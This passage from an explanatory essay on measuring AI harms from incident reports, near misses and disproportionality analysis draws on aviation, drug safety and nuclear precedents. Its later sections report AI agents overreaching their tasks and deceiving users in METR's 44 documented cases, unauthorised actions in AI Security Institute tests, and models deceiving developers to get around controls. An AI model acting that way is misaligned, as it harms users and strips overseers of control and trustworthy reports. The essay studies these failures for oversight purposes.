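Drug regulators have a similar problem. They receive reports of suspected side effects but often don't know how many people took each drug. They work around this with disproportionality analysis, which tests whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports on a drug.

Suppose a database holds 100 reports about the invented health chatbot and 900 about other chatbots (these figures are also invented):

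| | Reports of dangerous dosing advice | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| This chatbot | 30 | 70 |
| Other chatbots | 90 | 810 |

The reporting odds ratio is

(30 ÷ 70) ÷ (90 ÷ 810) ≈ 3.9.

The arithmetic is the same as in a case-control study, with the other reports serving as controls. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) gives a formula for the 95% interval, which here is about 2.4 to 6.2, so chance is a poor explanation.

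*Comparing Data-mining Algorithms Developed for Longitudinal Observational Databases* (2013) explains that the method needs no denominator because the unknown amount of use cancels out. For one chatbot, the expected number of dosing reports is

use × rate of dosing errors × share reported,

and the expected number of other reports is

use × rate of other problems × share reported.

Dividing the first by the second cancels out the effect of how much each chatbot is used. It also cancels out the share of problems reported, if people are equally likely to report both kinds. If they are more likely to report one kind, that difference cancels out too, as long as it is the same for every chatbot. The result is how common dosing errors are relative to the chatbot's other problems, compared with the same figure for its rivals.

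The result is therefore a signal, not a rate. Suppose the 100 reports came from 30 million conversations and the 900 from 90 million. Both groups then have one dosing report per million conversations. The odds ratio is 3.9 only because the chatbot draws fewer complaints about everything else, at 2.3 per million conversations compared with 9 in the other group. A company could lower its chatbot's odds ratio by making the chatbot worse in other ways, because that would add unrelated complaints.

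Publicity can also create a signal. If a newspaper reports on this chatbot's dosing errors, the chatbot's users may become more likely to report that problem, and the reporting shares no longer cancel. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which uses reports to find groups of people who suffer more harm than others, shows how to allow for this when the size of each group is known. If a group's share of reports is β times its share of the population, and its members report harm at most b times as readily as the average person, their risk is at least β ÷ b times the average. Suppose a chatbot has 20% of all users but 60% of the reports of dangerous doses, so that β is 3. If its users report at most 1.25 times as readily, their risk is at least 2.4 times the average. If they might report three times as readily, the reports don't show that their risk is above average.

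Searching for many signals at once produces false ones, as does watching many kinds of complaint. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) notes that the basic ratios have this weakness. After removing duplicate reports, the study of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, therefore also required more than 100 reports on a drug and a strict correction for the number of tests. The invented chatbot's 30 reports would not have met that minimum.

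As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of an AI incident database. The databases would make it difficult. With about 1,200 incidents spread over many products and harms, most combinations of product and harm would have very few incidents. Editors often don't know which product was involved, and duplicates in the OECD monitor could create a signal from one widely covered case. News coverage also probably depends on the combination of company and harm, since a famous chatbot's role in a death attracts more attention than either feature would alone, and the analysis wouldn't cancel out that bias. A regulator or company with thousands of user complaints in a consistent format would have much better data.

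### What a search for similar incidents can prove

One well-documented earlier case proves that an event is not unique. If the AI Incident Database contained a case from last year in which the same chatbot doubled a dose, the company could no longer describe the patient's overdose as unprecedented. The date of the earlier report would also help establish when the company could have known about the problem.

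The investigator has to read the sources behind an entry before relying on it, because the database records allegations and some turn out to be wrong, such as the claim that an agent deleted a season of a Swedish television show. The model behind the product may also have changed since the earlier incident. If that incident involved another company's chatbot, it shows that language models can make this mistake, which is useful for designing tests but is little evidence of how often the model under investigation makes it.

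Several matches still don't make a behaviour common, because the database records neither the exposure nor the share of cases it missed.

An empty search is even weaker evidence that the behaviour is rare. The invented chatbot gives about 3,000 dangerous answers a year. If one in 10,000 of them becomes a database entry, there is a 74% chance that a year passes with no entries. If the chatbot gave only 12 dangerous answers a year, the chance would be 99.9%. Making the chatbot 250 times safer would therefore make an empty search only about 1.3 times as likely.

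## What do near misses add?

The invented chatbot gives about 250 dangerous answers a month, but the company has heard of only one that put somebody in hospital. Most of the others were near misses, in which the same mistake happened to hurt nobody. An investigator who counts only injuries therefore discards most of the evidence.

Near misses usually far outnumber harms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% caused major harm.

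Investigators can detect a change sooner when they have more events to count. Suppose the company corrects the chatbot and halves the danger. If hospital admissions fall from one a month to one every two months, the company needs about two years of records from before the correction and two years from after it to have an even chance of detecting the difference. If pharmacists were finding 25 near misses a month before the correction and that number also halves, one month of records on each side gives about the same chance.

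### Near misses must share causes with the harm

Near misses are useful for a baseline only if they have the same causes as the harm. Suppose the chatbot also gives 5,000 wrong but harmless answers a month about vitamin tablets, because of a fault in its vitamin leaflets. If the company counted these as near misses, repairing the leaflets would cut its near-miss total by 95% without preventing any overdoses of blood thinners.

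Safety engineers have argued about the value of near misses since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Heinrich claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion.

The fixed ratio has little support. Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele point out that nobody can check it, because Heinrich's original records have not survived. The hospital study gives quite different proportions. Any such ratio depends on how many harmless events people report and on the hazard, since a wrong dose of a blood thinner injures people far more often than a wrong dose of vitamin C.

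Better evidence supports the idea that minor and major accidents share causes, at least within one kind of hazard. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) compared the causes of British railway incidents that ended in injury or death, in damage, or in a near miss. Only three of the 21 types of cause differed significantly in proportion across these three levels of severity.

Near misses can be a poor guide to harmful incidents when the two have different causes. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. But preventing slips and falls does little to stop a tower from overfilling with fuel. An AI company would make the same mistake if it took a drop in rude replies as evidence of fewer dosing errors. Investigators can test whether near misses and harmful cases share causes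 by comparing them, as in a case-control study, or by running both on a corrected version of the system.

### What pilots tell NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Washington's Dulles airport, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, an account of why confidential reporting works, United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

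The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots were unlikely to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so the FAA asked NASA to run the system. It has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976 and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

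The protections for reporters are specific. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA removes identifying details from each report and returns the strip bearing the reporter's name without keeping a copy. The FAA may not use the report in enforcement. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record a finding, but it won't fine the reporter or suspend their certificate if:

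- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person filed the report within ten days.

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

NASA warns against using voluntary reports to infer how common a problem is, in a memo at the start of its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a collection of 50 reports about drones. NASA receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their altitude, which could be more than half of all such events or a small fraction. Near collisions may also seem concentrated in one area only because pilots there know the reporting system better. The FAA also advises against using the reports for trends. Its *Business Rules* for the data add another filter,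 since fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter the searchable database.

NASA does treat the number of reports as a minimum for the number of events, but even that requires care because several people can report the same event. A programme for charter airlines recorded 2,079 reports of 1,458 events in 2025, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*. NASA also doesn't investigate what reporters tell it. The 50 drone reports include a collision with "a possible UAS or bird" and a near miss with what the pilot believed to be a kite or a drone.

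Near-miss reports are most valuable for explaining why something happened. One drone pilot flew over a restricted site because the app they normally used to check the airspace had closed, and the chart they used instead didn't mark the site. A count of airspace violations would not have shown either cause.

NASA also surveyed a random sample of pilots to estimate the rate of near misses, but Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, reports that reviewers advised against using the results to measure rates or trends. A National Academies committee found that some questions asked for information pilots wouldn't have without analysing the flight afterwards. Users of a health chatbot would have the same difficulty if a survey asked how often the chatbot had given them a wrong dose.

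### How close did the reactor come?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how likely each near miss was to have ended in damage to the reactor core. It does this through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which it set up in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

Analysts begin with the reports that plants must file about safety problems. If something disrupted the plant, such as a loss of grid power, they calculate the conditional core damage probability, meaning the chance that the disruption would have led to core damage. They take the failures that occurred as given and use a model of the plant to estimate how likely the remaining safety systems were to fail. If equipment was broken but nothing disrupted the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

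The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the basic threshold for a precursor at one in a million, although it can be higher for some disruptions. An event at one in 1,000 or above is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. The analysts include all equipment that was out of service at the time, even a pump down for routine maintenance, because it could not have served as a backup in an emergency.

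The estimates show why counting near misses can mislead. In 2024, plants filed 165 reports, and the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) identifies ten precursors for the year, one of which had no such report. In one of the ten, a reactor in Texas lost power from the grid and its emergency generators started as designed. The NRC put the chance of core damage at four in a million. Two of the 74 precursors over ten years accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

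### Which barriers were left?

An AI investigator can ask which barriers still stood between a near miss and the harm, and how often each one fails:

**chance of harm = P(first barrier fails) × P(second fails given that the first failed) × …**

Suppose the invented company adds a filter that misses one dangerous answer in ten. One user in five acts on a dangerous answer without checking it, and one in 20 of those users suffers serious harm (all figures are invented). The three near misses below start with the same mistake by the chatbot.

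| What happened | Barriers that could still have failed | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocked the answer | Filter, user's check, luck | 1 in 1,000 |
| The user read it and asked a pharmacist | User's check, luck | 1 in 100 |
| The user took the double dose and was unharmed | Luck | 1 in 20 |

Before the company added the filter, 250 dangerous answers reached users each month. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a serious injury, the investigator should expect about 2.5 serious injuries a month. The company knows of only one hospital admission, but there may have been others.

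Multiplying the ordinary failure rates is correct only if the barriers fail independently. If the filter checks doses against the same leaflet the chatbot uses, and that leaflet is for the wrong strength, the chatbot will give a wrong dose and the filter will pass it. An investigator who assumed that the filter caught nine in ten of those errors would underestimate the risk from them tenfold.

The NRC has decades of records on how often generators and pumps fail. AI companies have far less data, but they can measure a filter's miss rate by giving it answers that pharmacists have already judged dangerous. It is harder to find out how often users check advice, so the investigator should report a range. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* takes a simpler approach, using five warning levels to grade signs that people are losing control of AI. These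 grades help investigators decide which cases need attention first, but they can't be added together to estimate expected harm.

### Mistaking luck for safety

People often take a narrow escape as evidence that the system works. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants to judge the manager of a space mission in different versions of a story, where the manager's decisions stayed the same but the outcome changed. Participants rated the manager about as highly when luck alone had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong, and lower when the mission had failed.

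In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how, over several years, NASA engineers repeatedly found damage to the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each shuttle came back safely, and the engineers gradually came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this the "normalisation of deviance". On a cold morning in January 1986, the seals failed and seven astronauts died.

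The near misses had contained a warning about cold weather, but it was visible only when they were compared with the uneventful flights. Rings had been damaged in both warm and cool weather, so the flights with damage alone showed no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster looked at all the flights and found that rings had been damaged on all four with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

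In January 2025, an army helicopter hit an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. This collision also followed a long series of near misses. FlightGlobal reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found 15,214 close encounters between commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of them the aircraft came extremely close, according to FLYING. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters but did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time.

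Those 15,214 encounters without a collision were weak evidence of safety. If every encounter carried the same risk, the rule of three makes them compatible with a collision rate as high as about one in 5,000. With about 390 encounters a month, that highest rate would mean a collision roughly every 13 months.

Air traffic controllers near Reagan National Airport (DCA) often relied on helicopter pilots to see airliners and keep clear of them. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, explains that because this had worked repeatedly, controllers could find it harder to notice when it was going wrong, especially when busy. A person reviewing an AI agent's work could become less watchful in the same way after approving hundreds of harmless actions.

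Near-miss reports, like complaints and news stories, can also increase because people are paying more attention. A fall can be just as misleading. According to AIN (2025), when reports to the charter airlines' programme declined in 2025, the foundation that runs it suggested that safety might have improved, but cautioned that employees might only have been taking part less.

### METR's 44 cases

METR compiled the best-known list of misbehaviour by AI agents, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The list contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Cases did not have to involve harm to be included, so many of them are probably closer to near misses.

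| Source | Cases | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models | 18 | The most interesting, after a quick review of more than 100 cheating solutions |
| Anthropic's published system cards | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents, and METR kept cases with enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | The same search |
| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 | The companies shared them |

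None of the four sources has a count of exposure, such as the total number of agent runs, and METR deliberately picked striking examples from its own tests, so the 44 cases can't give a rate. Twenty-five of them involved both overreach (going beyond the task's limits) and deception, but this doesn't show what share of misbehaving agents deceive people, because deceptive cases are more likely to seem interesting enough to include.

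Anthropic's models account for seven times as many of the public cases as OpenAI's, but this may only mean that Anthropic published more detail. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. Companies could also withdraw from the assessment without METR disclosing it.

The list is still good evidence that such behaviour has precedents. It also contains some information about barriers, since no agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. METR therefore concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of the cases "if applied". Companies don't always apply it well. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took at least a week after the agents' first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, The Decoder reports.

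The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, according to Noqta (2026), a rate of about 8% with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 14%. However, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that the institute had turned on internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and that some of its prompts contained mistakes. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be far lower. Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, but nobody can calculate a separate rate for each of the seven models without knowing how many runs each had.

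### Which schemes exist for AI?

AI has no equivalent of the aviation system. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted scheme for tracking AI near misses as of July 2026. Some public databases accept near misses, but they depend on somebody noticing each one and publishing it.

The law mostly concerns actual harm. California's SB 53 is a partial exception. It also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition.

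The EU's Code of Practice covers near misses only as part of the report on a serious incident. If the invented company had signed the code, 250 dangerous answers that hurt nobody would not by themselves require a report.

Copying the aviation system would not be enough, because it relies on people knowing that they had a narrow escape. Pilots usually know, but a patient who ignores a wrong dose from an AI system may never learn that it was wrong, and no employee sees the conversation. However, AI companies' logs can record near misses that nobody reported. An investigator can sample those logs at random to estimate how often near misses happen, a rate that NASA's reports can't provide.

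### Should reporting be compulsory?

Voluntary schemes work only if companies join them. Wei and Heim report that the US railway regulator copied the aviation system and had NASA run its version, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. They doubt AI developers would be keener to join, because the developers compete fiercely and already hesitate to share technical details. Aviation also has strong unions that help run some of its reporting programmes, while AI companies have almost no unions.

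Compulsory reporting can bring in far more information and may change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in a US database of medical product problems because the law requires it. They also cite a study that found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%.

One argument against mandatory reporting is that people hide mistakes when admitting them is dangerous. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would be especially damaging for AI because investigators cannot count near misses without logs. A broad reporting duty could also overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and a vague one is easy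 to evade. After some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting laws, companies failed to report thefts in which the criminals had also taken the encryption key.

Many industries require reports of serious harm and leave near misses to voluntary schemes. Wei and Heim find broad agreement that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment. Voluntary reports help investigators learn why things go wrong, but they won't produce a baseline, because the share of near misses that people report is unknown.

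For that purpose, regulators could require companies to publish totals instead of a report on every near miss. The invented company would have pharmacists check a random sample of conversations each month and publish the number of dangerous answers, the size of the sample and the total number of conversations. The regulator would have to define "dangerous" and audit the sampling. Otherwise, a company could improve its figures by narrowing the definition. Employees could still report near misses confidentially, and a rise in their reports would not affect the published rate.
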